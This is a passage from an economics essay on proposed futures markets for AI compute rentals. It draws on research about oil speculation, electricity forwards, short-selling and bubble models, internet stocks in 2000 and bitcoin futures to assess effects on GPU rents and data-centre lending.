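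Neoclouds are somewhat like those spot traders in that they know whether a shortage comes from a late delivery of chips or from one customer's training run, while outsiders may know more about the long-term demand for AI. Speculators may also be able to destabilize prices when there are few sellers. *Price Destabilizing Speculation*, a later paper by Banerjee, Jagannathan and Wang with the same main title, models a commodity with two large sellers and no uncertainty. A speculator with storage can still create volatility by placing orders that lower the price when the speculator buys and raise it when the speculator sells. Consumers gain and the sellers lose.

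### The commodity boom of 2004–2008

Economists had a chance to test the storage link with oil. Knittel and Pindyck (2016) recount in *The Simple Economics of Commodity Price Speculation* that crude had never cost more than $40 a barrel until mid-2004. It reached $145 in July 2008, fell to about $30 by the end of that year and was back at $110 in 2011. Metal and grain prices also boomed. Over the same years, pension funds and other investors put large sums into commodity index funds, which buy futures on a fixed basket of commodities and replace each contract before it expires.

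Michael Masters, a hedge fund manager, told a US Senate committee in May 2008 that commodity index funds were driving the boom in commodity prices. He estimated that the money following commodity indices had grown from $13 billion at the end of 2003 to $260 billion in March 2008, while the 25 commodities in the indices had risen by an average of 183%. He also estimated that index investors had added 848 million barrels to the demand for oil futures in five years, almost as much as the 920-million-barrel rise in China's annual oil use. The comparison is misleading because China consumed the oil, whereas an index fund never takes delivery and sells its old contracts when it buys new ones.

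In 2012, Ke Tang and Wei Xiong found better evidence of an effect. They compared commodities inside the two main indices with commodities outside them. Among indexed commodities, the average correlation between returns rose from about 0.1 in the early 2000s to about 0.5 in 2009. Among the others, it rose only to about 0.2. Commodity futures in China, which had little contact with the index funds, showed no similar change before the financial crisis. The funds probably made unrelated commodities move together, but prices can move together and still be at the right level on average.

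Kenneth Singleton's 2014 study of oil addressed the level more directly. Using weekly futures returns from September 2006 to January 2010, it found that three months of growth in index positions predicted higher prices afterwards. The CFTC published no weekly index positions for oil, so Singleton inferred them from positions in farm commodities. James Hamilton and Jing Cynthia Wu later found that the relationship depended on the large price swings around the 2007–2009 recession and did not hold in later data.

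Scott Irwin and Dwight Sanders are the best-known critics of Masters. In a 2010 study for the OECD, they found that changes in weekly index positions from June 2006 to December 2009 generally did not help predict the next price change, and that larger positions tended to come before calmer prices. With Robert Merrin, they had also pointed out that cattle and hogs attracted heavy index investment without a boom, while rice and milk boomed without index investment. A survey by CFTC staff found that index positions in oil fell from 408,000 contracts to 363,000 in the first half of 2008, even as the price rose from about $96 to $140.

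Tests of this kind can miss a slow build-up over years because weekly prices are noisy. Brian Henderson, Neil Pearson and Li Wang avoided this problem in 2015 by studying banks that sell notes linked to commodity prices. The banks buy futures to hedge the notes, on dates unrelated to news about the commodity. Futures prices rose by a few tenths of one percent around those dates, so buying that isn't based on new information can move a futures price at least a little.

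Inventories can be used to test whether speculation is raising the spot price, even without data on traders. If speculators hold the spot price of oil above the level that balances supply and demand, users cut back, producers pump more, and somebody has to store the difference. The world used about 85 million barrels of oil a day in 2008. If a 10% price rise reduces use by 1% and increases output by 1%, keeping the price 20% too high would create a surplus of 3.4 million barrels a day. After a year, the surplus would total 1.2 billion barrels, about four times US commercial crude stocks at the time.

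No such stockpile appeared. Knittel and Pindyck cite a 2009 study in which James Smith noted that inventories fell between 2004 and 2008, and that producers outside the OPEC cartel gave no sign of holding oil back. Their own model combines production, consumption, inventories and the gap between spot and futures prices. They estimate that speculation lowered oil prices on average or left them about the same, and reduced the peaks by roughly 5%. The conclusion would fail only if neither supply nor demand responded much to price.

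Falling inventories are not quite conclusive, because speculators may have been adding to stocks while a surge in consumption drained them faster. Kilian and Murphy (2014), in *The Role of Inventories and Speculative Trading in the Global Market*, allow for this by estimating all the causes together from monthly data. In their model, speculative buying raises the price and inventories at the same time, whereas a surge in consumption comes with a busier world economy. They attribute the 2003–2008 price rise to consumption and rule out speculation. Their method can detect speculation, since it found that speculation played an important role in 1979, 1986 and 1990.

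In *Quantifying the Speculative Component in the Real Price of Oil*, Kilian and Lee found that speculative demand for oil stocks added between $5 and $14 to the price in mid-2008. Knittel and Pindyck's 5% effect was in the opposite direction. Both effects are small compared with the overall rise in the price, which more than tripled in four years.

### What people can hold back in the compute market

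Nobody can store an hour of chip time, so traders can't use the carry trade, in which they buy a good now and hold it to deliver later. Even if speculators doubled the futures price for next March, tonight's rental price would still depend on the supply of chips now running and the demand for them.

In any case, futures prices may be too low to reward storage. According to Fortune (2026), Kalshi's forward curves suggest fairly constant compute prices. Fortune also reports that trading in compute contracts on Kalshi and its rival Polymarket is tiny compared with trading in oil futures. MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve* discusses the view that rents for future delivery are below today's because traders expect supply to catch up and newer chips to do more for the money.

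Users can, however, move their work from one month to another. If the futures price for next month is $3.00 an hour and an hour costs $2.50 today, a company with 100,000 hours of testing saves $50,000 by running it now. Decisions like this raise today's rent and lower next month's, much as storage would. If next month looks cheaper, the company can wait, and today's rent falls. But AI developers racing to release models won't wait long. And when every chip is busy, they can bring work forward only by outbidding someone else.

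Longer rentals respond to futures more directly. Suppose a one-year H100 rental costs $2.35 an hour, as SemiAnalysis reported for March 2026, while the next twelve monthly futures average $2.80. A neocloud could refuse the one-year deal, rent its chips out month by month and sell the futures. It would lock in about 45 cents more an hour, or $3,942 per chip over the year's 8,760 hours. Neoclouds would therefore demand more for one-year deals, and one-year rents would rise straight away. On-demand rents might fall, since more chips would be available by the month.

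Basis risk would keep futures prices only loosely tied to rental prices. The CFTC believes that most of the value in the compute market is in private agreements between two companies. A small futures market is therefore more likely to follow the rents set in those agreements than to lead them.

A rising forward curve could also encourage renters to keep capacity they don't need yet, but hoarding is expensive. A renter with a fixed rate of $2.50 an hour pays $5,475 to keep one chip idle for three months. If market rents then go to $4.00 for a month, the renter saves $1,095 and loses money overall. If they stay at $4.00 for a year, the renter saves $13,140 and comes out ahead. Hoarding therefore makes sense only for a renter who expects a long shortage, and even that renter would make more by subletting the chip in the meantime, which keeps it in use.

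The chips themselves can be stored, but they age and earn nothing in storage. An owner who could rent out a chip for $1,000 a month gives up $6,000 by storing it for six months, so storage makes sense mainly when no data centre with power is available to house it. Speculation in chips might also be slow to affect rents. Barkr's index of GPU resale prices stood at a record 118.2 in March 2026, up from 100 in July 2024, but Barkr argues that resale and rental prices move differently.

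Memory chips are a more conventional commodity than computing time because they can be stored. Trading Technologies, a trading-software company, reports that Architect plans perpetual futures on DRAM, a common type of memory, as well as on GPU rents. A perpetual future never expires, and regular payments between buyers and sellers keep its price near the spot price. If the DRAM contract traded well above spot, a trader could buy memory, store it, sell the contract and collect those payments. As in the oil trade, this would raise the spot price today. It would affect GPU rents later, through the cost of new servers.

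Architect also wants to let customers exchange futures for real GPU capacity through a network described in Markets Media's *Compute Becomes Currency of the AI Age*. Such delivery would keep the futures price close to actual rents in the month the contract expires, but it would not let anyone carry GPU hours from one month into the next.

### Electricity as the closest comparison

Power companies cannot store large amounts of electricity cheaply, yet traders have dealt in power futures since the 1990s. Bessembinder and Lemmon (2002), in *Equilibrium Pricing and Optimal Hedging in Electricity Forward Markets*, modeled how the forward price is set when nobody can buy power and store it to deliver later. In their model, generators, whose costs climb steeply as demand grows, trade forward contracts with retailers, who buy power at the spot price and resell it at a fixed one. Both dislike risk.

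In this model, the spot price depends only on demand and the generators' costs. By the day of delivery, a generator has already made or lost money on its forward contracts, so they do not change how much power it can profitably produce. Forward trading therefore affects who bears the cost of a price spike but does not change the size of the spike.

The forward price can still be a poor forecast. Bessembinder and Lemmon's equation has the form

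forward price = expected spot price − a × variance + b × skewness,

where a and b are usually positive. Skewness is a measure of lopsidedness, and it is high for power because prices are moderate most of the time and occasionally leap. In a quiet season a busy day helps retailers, who sell more power at a profit, so they have little need of protection and the forward price settles below the expected spot price. In a peak season a spike forces them to sell at a loss. If power costs $30 on nine days in ten and $300 on the tenth, the average is $57, but a nervous retailer might happily pay $65.

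AI companies that charge a fixed monthly subscription are in a similar position to those retailers. If rents are prone to spikes, futures could trade above the expected rent whenever chips are scarce, and a lender who treated the futures price as a forecast would overestimate future rents. Heavy selling by chip owners would push futures prices down. *Arbitrage and rents in European long-term transmission rights* (2026) describes a 2015 study by Fleten and colleagues, which found that the overnight premium in Nordic and German power futures was positive while generators did most of the hedging, then shrank or turned negative once retailers arrived. *The Price of Power* found that payment for risk made up a large part of forward prices in the young US power market.

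Forward trading affects the spot price if a supplier is big enough to influence that price. Hesamzadeh, Biggar and colleagues (2019) explain in *The Impact of Generator Market Power on the Electricity Hedge Market* that a generator's incentive to move the spot price depends strongly on how much it has sold in advance. Suppose a neocloud with 10,000 chips can raise the rent from $2.50 to $2.80 an hour per chip by switching off 1,000 of them. Its income would rise from $25,000 an hour to $25,200, a gain of $200. If it had already sold futures on 5,000 chips at $2.50, it would lose $1,500 an hour on them, so it would keep every chip running. If it had bought those futures instead, it would gain an extra $1,500 an hour. Large neoclouds that hedge by selling futures should therefore be less inclined to hold capacity back, while regulators should watch a neocloud that buys futures for possible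 manipulation.

Unlike electricity, compute goes out of date. *A Defaultable-Commodity Framework for Compute Capacity Contracts* (2026) treats reserved capacity as a good that buyers can't store, that loses value as new chips arrive on a known schedule, and whose seller may go bankrupt. A falling forward curve therefore doesn't necessarily mean that traders expect a glut.

Federico Bandi's *(Early) AI Compute Asset Pricing* (2026), which cites Bessembinder and Lemmon, examines what compute prices reveal. According to the passages that the CFTC quotes, the price reflects the cost of chips, energy and data centres on the supply side, and the value of training and running AI models, and ultimately how widely people adopt AI, on the demand side. Futures would let financial markets "aggregate and reveal information about the future of the AI economy". If Bandi is right that people will learn from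 these prices, the prices can also mislead them.

### Mistaking speculation for news

Michael Sockin and Wei Xiong showed in 2015 how a futures price could move the spot price even if no one stores the commodity. In their model, many producers need the same commodity and sell their goods to one another. Each has only a rough idea of how strong the world economy is and wants to produce more if the others will, so they all watch the commodity's price for clues. A higher price discourages buying by raising producers' costs, but it also suggests that other producers are seeing strong demand, which encourages buying. If the second effect is strong enough, producers buy more as the price rises.

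A futures market gives the producers another price to watch. When speculators push that price up for reasons unrelated to economic growth, producers may mistake the rise for a sign of growth, expand and buy more of the commodity today, which raises the spot price. Sockin and Xiong thought this might help to explain early 2008, when the price of oil rose by more than 40% in six months although the US economy was already in recession.

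Their argument also shows a gap in the inventory test. The test assumes that when speculation raises the price, users cut back and the unused oil goes into storage. But users who take the higher price as good news may not cut back, so inventories need not rise. Kilian and Murphy's method would then count the extra buying as ordinary consumption. Nobody has measured how much of the oil boom, if any, came about this way.

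For compute, the producers in this model would be companies that build products on rented chips. Suppose a startup sees the one-year futures price jump and concludes that rivals expect a surge in customers. It brings its launch forward and rents more chips this week. If enough companies do the same, today's rental price rises and every chip is in use, which makes the surge look real.

A sensible reader of futures prices will allow for some speculation. Suppose that news about demand typically moves the price by 20 cents, and speculation typically moves it by another 10 cents. The best guess for the share of each price move that is news is the variance from news divided by the total variance, which is 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.01), or 80%.

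| Typical move due to speculation | Share of each move that readers treat as news | Typical error in their estimate of demand due to speculation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 80% | 8 cents |
| 20 cents | 50% | 10 cents |
| 40 cents | 20% | 8 cents |

The error stays modest even in the bottom row, because people mostly ignore a price they know to be noisy. A new market is more dangerous because nobody knows yet how noisy its price is. If speculation moves the price by 40 cents but people assume it moves it by only 10, they treat 80% of every move as news and the typical error is 32 cents. Stein's result suggests that a noisy price would also make it harder for neoclouds to tell a lasting change in demand from a temporary one.

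Detecting the effect would be difficult. If a speculative futures price led neoclouds to charge too much, some chips would stand idle, and those idle chips could be evidence of speculation, as full storage tanks can be for oil. The CFTC has asked whether listing futures would change companies' incentives to disclose how much of their capacity is in use. But if the futures price led AI companies to rent more chips, utilisation would be high and the rent would look like the result of ordinary demand. Researchers would do better to look for futures trades with a known cause unrelated to AI, such as a fund selling to repay its investors, and check whether rents moved in the following days.

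## What happens when a market gains a way to bet on falling prices

People who think AI chips will earn more than their price implies can buy some, but those who think the chips will earn less have no equally direct way to profit and mostly stay out of the market. Futures would change this, because selling a contract is as easy as buying one. The effect on a boom depends on how far prices have risen before the pessimists can sell, and how suddenly they start selling.

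### Prices set by optimists

Edward Miller set out the basic argument in 1977. Suppose ten investors value an asset at $1, $2 and so on up to $10. Each can hold one unit, and only three units exist. The investors who value it at $8, $9 and $10 outbid the rest, so the price is between $7 and $8, although the average valuation is $5.50. The other seven investors think the price is too high, but their opinions have no effect on it.

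If each investor can also sell one unit short, which means borrowing a unit, selling it and buying it back later, the price is $4. At that price, six investors want to buy, the three with the lowest valuations want to sell short, and the one who values the asset at exactly $4 does nothing. The six buyers hold the three existing units and the three sold short, so supply equals demand.

That is below the average valuation, because somebody has to hold the three real units and nobody can hold more than one. Futures contracts have no fixed supply that somebody must hold. Every purchase needs a matching sale, so five of these investors would buy, five would sell, and the price would be between $5 and $6, around the average.

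Without short selling, disagreement alone can raise the price. If the ten investors all moved halfway towards the average, their valuations would run from $3.25 to $7.75 and the price would drop to between $6.25 and $6.75. So a boom can start when opinions spread out, even if people are no more optimistic on average. New technologies tend to widen disagreement, and Scheinkman treats them as the typical trigger for bubbles in *Speculation, Trading, and Bubbles*.

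One objection to Miller's result is that investors should realise the pessimists are missing. The one who is willing to pay $10 might wonder why nobody else is. Douglas Diamond and Robert Verrecchia modelled investors who make this allowance, and in their model prices are not too high on average. Miller's result therefore depends on investors sticking to their own opinions when they should be more suspicious, which is likely in a boom.

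### Paying for the chance to resell

Michael Harrison and David Kreps showed in 1978 that an asset's price can exceed even the most optimistic investor's valuation. For example, suppose an asset will make a single payment in two years. News will arrive after one year, and two groups of investors will interpret it in opposite ways. If the news favours large AI models, group A will value the asset at $80 and group B at $40. If it favours small models, the valuations will be reversed. Both groups think either outcome is equally likely, so neither would pay more than $60 today if it had to keep the asset until the payment.

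But the owner can resell the asset next year, when one of the groups will pay $80 for it whatever the news. Ignoring interest, the asset is therefore worth $80 to either group today, $20 more than either expects it to earn. Short selling would remove that premium. If next year's pessimists could sell short until the price settled halfway between the two groups' valuations, at $60, nobody would pay more than $60 now.

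José Scheinkman and Wei Xiong later suggested that these disagreements could come from overconfidence. In their 2003 model, investors trust different pieces of information too much, so the most optimistic investors keep changing, and the bubble comes with heavy trading. Scheinkman also argues that some well-known bubbles collapsed partly because the supply of the asset grew. In Miller's setting, raising the supply from three units to six lowers the price to between $4 and $5 without anyone changing their mind.

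The price of a chip, a long rental contract or a share in a neocloud can include a premium for resale, but tonight's rent can't, because nobody can store chip time. According to *AI Token Futures Market* (2026), the price of an H100 rose from about $25,000 to more than $40,000 in the 2023 shortage, and some buyers hoarded chips to speculate. Someone who thought $40,000 was far too high could decline to buy, but could hardly borrow an H100 and sell it to bet on a fall.

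### Borrowing first, short selling later

The best-known theory of what happens next comes from *Tranching, CDS, and Asset Prices* (Fostel and Geanakoplos, 2012), which was written to explain the American housing bubble and crash. Each investor in the model starts with one unit of cash and one unit of a risky asset. In the main example, the asset pays 1 if things go well and 0.2 if they go badly. The investors differ only in how likely they think the good outcome is.

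If nobody can borrow, the most optimistic 45% or so of investors end up owning all of the asset. Its price is 0.83, which is what the least optimistic of these owners thinks it is worth. If buyers can borrow 0.2 against each unit, the amount it will pay even if things go badly, the most optimistic 37% can afford the entire supply. The least optimistic owner is then more optimistic than before, so the price rises to 0.89.

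The price rises further, to 1.00, if owners can also split the asset's income into separate securities, which is called tranching. Some investors want the piece that pays in good times and others want the piece that pays in bad times, so together they pay more for the pieces than any of them would pay for the whole.

Credit default swaps have the opposite effect and lower the asset's price. A swap is insurance that pays out if an asset fails to pay in full, and pessimists can buy one without owning the asset. Optimists sell this insurance and have to set cash aside as collateral, which leaves them less to spend on the asset. With both tranching and swaps available, the price is 0.64.

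Fostel and Geanakoplos then stretch the model over ten periods, each of which will probably bring a small piece of bad news. Tranching is available throughout. The table shows how the price responds to the first two pieces of bad news, depending on when the swaps arrive. (The 13% comes from the paper's rounded prices, and the other percentages are the paper's own.)

| When swaps arrive | Starting price | Price after two pieces of bad news | Fall |
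|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.67 | 0.58 | 13% |
| Never | 1.16 | 0.96 | 17% |
| In period 2, as everyone expected | 0.81 | 0.59 | 28% |
| In period 2, as a surprise | 1.16 | 0.63 | 46% |

A price of 1.16 is remarkable because the asset can never pay more than 1. The price after the bad news is nearly the same in three of the four rows, so the size of the crash depends mostly on how high the price was beforehand. If investors know that swaps are coming, much of the fall happens as soon as they find out.

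The paper also models the innovations arriving in their presumed historical order, each as a surprise. The price starts at 0.83, rises to 0.99 when borrowing becomes possible and to 1.16 with tranching, then drops to 0.63 when swaps appear. The news is slightly bad throughout, so the innovations alone cause the boom and most of the crash.

The timing fits what happened in American housing. The average down payment fell from about 14% in 2000 to 2.7% in mid-2006 among the half of riskier borrowers who put down the least. Standardised swaps on mortgages appeared in 2005, and the crash followed. But this is a single episode, and the model takes the order of the inventions as given. Fostel and Geanakoplos note that swaps seem to appear in a market only after people start to worry about default. If so, swaps could arrive just before a crash without doing much to cause it.

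A futures contract lets pessimists bet on falling prices, but it also lets optimists take a large position with little money. In the paper's closest case, investors can borrow against the asset and trade swaps backed by cash. The price is 0.61, still well below the price of 0.83 with neither. Swaps have no effect in the model if only owners of the asset can buy them, since an insured owner might as well hold cash. By analogy, a neocloud that sells futures to hedge its own chips would do little to bring down an inflated price. Most of the downward pressure would come from outsiders selling futures.

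In a later paper, Fostel and Geanakoplos (2016) extend their analysis to investment. Compared with a market in which people can trade every risk separately, borrowing against an asset always leads to too much investment and swaps always lead to too little. A late switch from borrowing to swaps would therefore take building from too much to too little, the kind of swing that matters most in compute.

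### Internet shares in 2000

Internet companies make a good test because their boom was extreme and some of their shares were hard to borrow. *DotCom Mania* (Ofek and Richardson, 2003) reports that the sector returned over 1,000% between early 1998 and February 2000 and lost all of it by the end of 2000. In February 2000, short sellers had borrowed and sold 2.8% of the average internet company's shares, compared with 1.8% for other companies, and paid about one percentage point a year more to borrow them.

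Their main evidence comes from lock-ups, the promises that founders, employees and early backers usually make not to sell their shares for some months after a company goes public. Lock-ups keep out potential pessimists more thoroughly than any limit on short selling, because these insiders can't sell even the shares they own. Over the 21 trading days around the end of a lock-up, the average internet share lost 8.6% relative to other internet shares. The number of insiders selling in a month rose from fewer than one per company to about four. By the summer of 2000, almost $300 billion of shares had come out of lock-up, which Ofek and Richardson believe helped burst the bubble.

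They also give a larger figure, a loss of as much as 33% relative to the sector over the longer run, mostly because the shares stopped outperforming the sector rather than because they fell. Before the March 2000 crash, shares beat the sector by an average of 0.23% a day while under lock-up and 0.01% a day afterward. After the crash this difference disappeared, perhaps because the remaining optimists had already lost their enthusiasm.

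Lock-ups are also an imperfect guide to futures, because futures let pessimists into the market without adding any shares. When a lock-up ends, new sellers and more shares arrive at the same time, and the extra supply could lower the price by itself. Some insiders also sell only because they don't want all their wealth in one company.

Limits on short selling distorted some prices. In 2000 the technology company 3Com sold part of its subsidiary Palm to the public and planned to give the rest to 3Com shareholders, who would receive 1.5 Palm shares for each 3Com share they owned. Palm closed its first day at $95.06 and 3Com at $81.81. The Palm shares due on each 3Com share were worth $142.59, so investors valued the rest of 3Com at minus $60.78 a share.

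In *Options and the Bubble*, Battalio and Schultz (2006) doubt that this was typical. A trader can sell short without borrowing shares by using options, which give their owner the right to buy or sell at a fixed price. Someone who buys the right to sell at $100, and sells another trader the right to buy at $100, will end up selling at $100 whatever the share price does. If barriers to short selling had been keeping internet share prices up, it should have been cheaper to buy the shares through options than on the stock market. Ofek and Richardson found signs of this in 36% of their option prices for internet companies, compared with 24% for others.

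However, their option prices were from 4:02 p.m. and their share prices from 4:00 p.m. or earlier, and in a volatile market even two minutes can create a false gap between the two. Battalio and Schultz used prices matched to the second, from late January to early June 2000. At first, 22% of their option prices also seemed to offer a riskless profit. After they removed quotes at which nobody could have traded, less than 1% did, and these cases were more common outside the internet sector. Selling short through options brought in about 99.5% of what an ordinary short sale would have.

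Both studies may be right, but about different companies. Battalio and Schultz had data on 49 companies with very actively traded options, 14 of them internet companies. Shares in these companies were probably easier to sell short than those of a newly listed company like Palm. But if pessimists could cheaply bet against the best-known internet companies and prices still soared, a way to bet on falling prices is not enough to prevent a bubble.

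Pessimists may hesitate to bet on falling prices even when they can. Battalio and Schultz cite Owen Lamont and Jeremy Stein, who found that short selling across the market tends to decline as share prices near a peak. Someone who sells short a year too early can run out of money before prices fall. Battalio and Schultz also cite Stewart Mayhew and Vassil Mihov, who studied shares on which the Chicago Board Options Exchange listed options between 1980 and 1997. After the listings, investors did not rush to bet against these shares and their prices did not fall. This study is better evidence than any single crash because it covers many listings over 17 years.

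### Bitcoin in December 2017

The price of bitcoin peaked at $19,511 on 17 December 2017, the day CME opened trading in bitcoin futures. *How Futures Trading Changed Bitcoin Prices* (Hale, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2018), a short paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, applies the theory of Fostel and Geanakoplos to the fall that followed. In this account, optimists had pushed the price up while pessimists had no way to bet against it, and futures gave them one. Two earlier falls in 2017 had reversed within about a month, but in late April 2018 the price was still below its December peak.

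Bitcoin's price before the launch fits the theory less well. In the model, announcing a futures market lowers the price immediately. But bitcoin cost less than $7,000 when CME announced its plan, and the price roughly tripled in the seven weeks before the launch. *How do futures contracts affect Bitcoin prices?* (Bouoiyour and Selmi) finds that the futures raised the price immediately after the announcement and that the effect faded once trading began. Buyers may have taken CME's interest as a sign that large institutions were about to invest.

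Pessimists already had some ways to bet against bitcoin before December 2017. Hale and colleagues write that no market for bitcoin derivatives existed before then, but offshore exchanges such as BitMEX were already offering them. The new contracts gave American institutions a regulated way to sell short, but few used it at first. Trading in the first week averaged about 12,000 bitcoins' worth of contracts, compared with spot market turnover that Hale and colleagues put at 200,000.

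Chance could also explain much of the match between the launch date and the peak. *Dissection of Bitcoin's Multiscale Bubble History from January 2012 to February 2018* (2018) identifies three major bubble peaks and ten smaller ones in those six years. A random launch date would have fallen within a week of one of these 13 peaks up to 9% of the time. An exact match is much less likely, but a peak on 10 December, when the rival exchange Cboe launched its own futures, would have looked just as suspicious. Launch dates are also not random, because exchanges launch products when public interest is high, and interest is often highest near a peak.

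CME announced its plan for compute futures on 12 May 2026, and Ornn's H100 index peaked later that month. The two events are probably unrelated, because no CME contract had traded by then.

Research since 2018 has concentrated on bitcoin's volatility, with mixed results. *The Effects of the Introduction of Bitcoin Futures on the Volatility* (2019) uses minute-by-minute prices and finds that volatility rose briefly after the launch, then fell below its earlier level. *What effect did the introduction of Bitcoin futures have* estimates how the price would have behaved without futures and concludes that the futures may have raised volatility and lowered returns. Both have trouble separating the effect of the futures from everything else that was happening to bitcoin that winter. *Causal effect of regulated Bitcoin futures on volatility and volume* (2021) mentions a suggestion that media coverage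 contributed to the volatility of late 2017.

*The impact of derivatives on spot markets* (Augustin, Rubtsov and Shin, 2022) has a better control group. The new futures covered only bitcoin's price in US dollars, so the study uses bitcoin's prices in other currencies for comparison. It covers ten currencies on 14 exchanges, according to the authors' summary for the Global Risk Institute. After the futures launched, dollar prices on different exchanges moved closer together and became less volatile relative to prices in the other currencies.

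This is good evidence that futures can make a spot market work better from day to day. But it can't settle the question about the crash, because bitcoin crashed in every currency and a comparison between currencies removes any change they all share.

### When new contracts add risk

In the research discussed so far, letting pessimists into the market moved prices closer to the average opinion. Another line of research suggests less favorable effects when people who disagree get more ways to bet against each other.

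*Speculation and Risk Sharing with New Financial Assets* (Simsek, 2013) divides the risk traders carry into two parts. One is the risk they would still carry if they all agreed, which new contracts can reduce through hedging. The other comes from betting on their disagreements, and new contracts always increase it by creating new bets and making existing ones larger. When disagreements are big enough, total risk rises.

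The second effect is less obvious, so here is an example. A trader who expects chip rents to rise buys shares in a neocloud. The share price typically moves by $3, but rents account for only $2 of that if they moved alone. (The variances are 9 and 4, and the other 5 comes from things like the company's debts and management.) The trader expects to gain 90 cents a share and sizes the position by a common rule,

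position = expected gain ÷ (0.1 × variance),

which comes to 0.90 ÷ 0.9, or one share.

If a futures contract offers the same exposure to rents and nothing else, the expected gain is still 90 cents but the variance is only 4, so the rule gives 2.25 contracts. The trader's typical gain or loss rises from $3.00 to $4.50. By the same calculation, a trader with the opposite view also takes a larger position. Although one of them is wrong, both traders believe the futures are a better bet.

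Simsek's result is about how much traders win and lose. It doesn't imply that rents will move more, although a trader with larger losses is more likely to have to sell in a hurry.

*More hedging instruments may destabilize markets* (Brock, Hommes and Wagener, 2009) finds that new hedging contracts can destabilize prices. In its model, traders use simple forecasting rules and switch to whichever has worked best recently. When new contracts let them hedge more of the risks they know about, they feel safer and take larger positions. Larger positions increase the gains from good forecasts and the losses from bad ones, so more traders switch to the rule that has just done well.

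In the model, the share of traders using a rule is proportional to e^(−k × error²), where "error" is the rule's latest forecasting mistake and k rises as perceived risk falls. If one rule was off by 0.5 and the other by 1, 68% of traders use the more accurate rule when k is 1. If new contracts cut perceived risk to a quarter of its previous level, k rises to 4 and that share rises to 95%, so one lucky forecast is enough to draw nearly all traders to the same rule.

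In *Complex evolutionary systems in behavioural finance*, Wagener gives an example in which some traders expect a price close to fundamental value and others expect recent price movements to continue. With enough new contracts, a steady price starts to fluctuate. Adding traders with perfect foresight drives out anyone whose rule gives wrong forecasts even when the market is calm. Trend followers can survive, though, for the same reason that free forecasts did in Brock and Hommes's cobweb model.

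The model overstates the danger. Its traders account for risk in the asset's income but not for price swings that other traders cause, and only their own caution limits their positions, whereas real exchanges also require margin. Still, traders commonly copy whoever made money recently, and compute futures would make it easier to do so with borrowed money.

### What compute futures would add to short selling of AI shares

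Unlike people who wanted to bet against American mortgages in 2003, investors who think AI is overvalued can already short shares in Nvidia and CoreWeave, or buy options that pay off if the shares fall. CME's plans for the futures have also been public since May 2026, so their launch would not be a surprise. Both facts suggest that the launch itself would cause a much smaller drop than the 46% in the surprise case.

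The futures add a way to bet on rents alone. A trader who sells all 36 of CME's monthly contracts for one chip covers 26,280 hours of rent, and gains $2,628 for every ten cents that the average hourly rent is below the average contract price. This is close to selling short the chip's income, which was impossible in 2023. If it leads people to pay less for chips, it could slow overbuilding. But because the bet carries fewer unrelated risks, traders in Simsek's model would also make it larger.

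However, traders who short H100 futures can profit even if the AI boom continues. They might sell because they expect the boom to end, or because they expect Nvidia's next chip to be so good that nobody wants an H100. Two executives at Marex, a broker that plans to deal in compute contracts, point out in Chief Investment Officer's *AI's Trillion-Dollar Blind Spot* that the big cloud companies are developing their own chips. If those chips succeed, rents for Nvidia chips could fall while AI thrives. A lender who saw the futures price drop would have to work out whether sellers expected weaker demand for AI or competition from other chips.

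It is also unclear who will trade the futures. *Hedge funds eye compute futures as brokers prepare for AI derivatives market* (Hedgeweek, October 2026) reports that hedge funds are interested, partly because they could trade the gap between energy and compute prices. Smaller investors may take part through funds. ProShares and Rex Shares applied within days of the May announcement to launch funds linked to CME's contracts, according to 鲍's *像对冲原油一样对冲算力？* on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Some of these funds would multiply a buyer's gains and losses, and others would rise when the futures fell.

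If these funds attract mostly AI enthusiasts, the futures will at first work more like the borrowing in Fostel and Geanakoplos's model than like the swaps, and the forward curve will start too high. Sceptics might come only after the gap has grown. The balance of money between the leveraged and inverse funds in the first weeks of trading would be a useful clue to whether this is happening.

In this theory, delaying the market can also make a bust worse. Hedgeweek reports that in August 2026 the CFTC stopped exchanges from listing compute derivatives until it had finished collecting public comments, and that Kalshi withdrew its related contracts. Meanwhile, companies have kept borrowing to build data centres. If AI assets are overpriced, a longer wait gives optimists more time to push prices up before investors can bet directly against rents, and the eventual fall will be larger. But the internet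 boom grew even though investors could bet cheaply against many of its best-known companies, so an early launch would not necessarily prevent a bubble.

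## How futures prices could steer lending and the building of data centres

Neoclouds pay for much of their building with loans, so lenders have to judge what a chip will earn years from now. A traded forward curve would give every lender the same estimate of each month's rent. The chips bought with their loans would then lower later rents. If the curve were too high, lenders would finance too many chips, pushing rents even further below it.

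### A loan sized on a curve that is 20% too high

Lenders to such projects usually estimate the income left after running costs, then set the loan payments some way below it. For example, a neocloud might buy a chip for $40,000, including installation, and rent it out every hour of the month. Power, space and staff cost 60 cents an hour. If the forward curve shows an average rent of $2.40 an hour for the next three years, the chip should earn ($2.40 − $0.60) × 730 = $1,314 a month after running costs. If the lender wants this income to be 1.2 times the loan payment, the neocloud can pay $1,095 a month. At 1% interest a month, 36 such payments repay a loan of about $32,970.

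Rents actually average $2.00. Running costs stay the same, so the chip earns $1,022 a month after costs, and the neocloud is $73 short on every payment. An accurate curve would have supported a loan of only $25,640, so a curve that was 20% too high made the loan 29% too large.

Other lenders use the same curve, so they all err in the same direction. If they finance 10% more chips as a result, and this lowers rents by another 10%, the gap triples.

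| Average rent | Income after running costs, per month | Loan payment | Surplus or shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.40, as on the curve | $1,314 | $1,095 | +$219 |
| $2.00, curve 20% too high | $1,022 | $1,095 | −$73 |
| $1.80, after 10% more building | $876 | $1,095 | −$219 |

In the bottom row, the shortfall is $7,884 per chip over three years. If the neocloud has no other money, the lender loses a fifth of the loan.

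The estimate of 10% extra building may be too low. With the larger loan, the neocloud needs about $7,030 of its own money for each chip, compared with $14,360 if the futures curve were accurate. The same savings could therefore buy about twice as many chips, if Nvidia can supply them and there is power to run them.

If the neocloud stops paying, the lender can seize the chip and sell it. After a year the neocloud still owes about $23,260, so if a better model has halved the chip's resale price to $20,000 by then, the sale won't fully repay the loan. *Brian Judge homes in on the growing mismatch*, an opinion piece on AI debt, estimates that chips make up about half the cost of an AI data centre and are effectively unusable after three to five years. A better chip also lowers the rent on the old one, so the rent that funds the repayments and the resale value that backs the loan tend to fall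 together.

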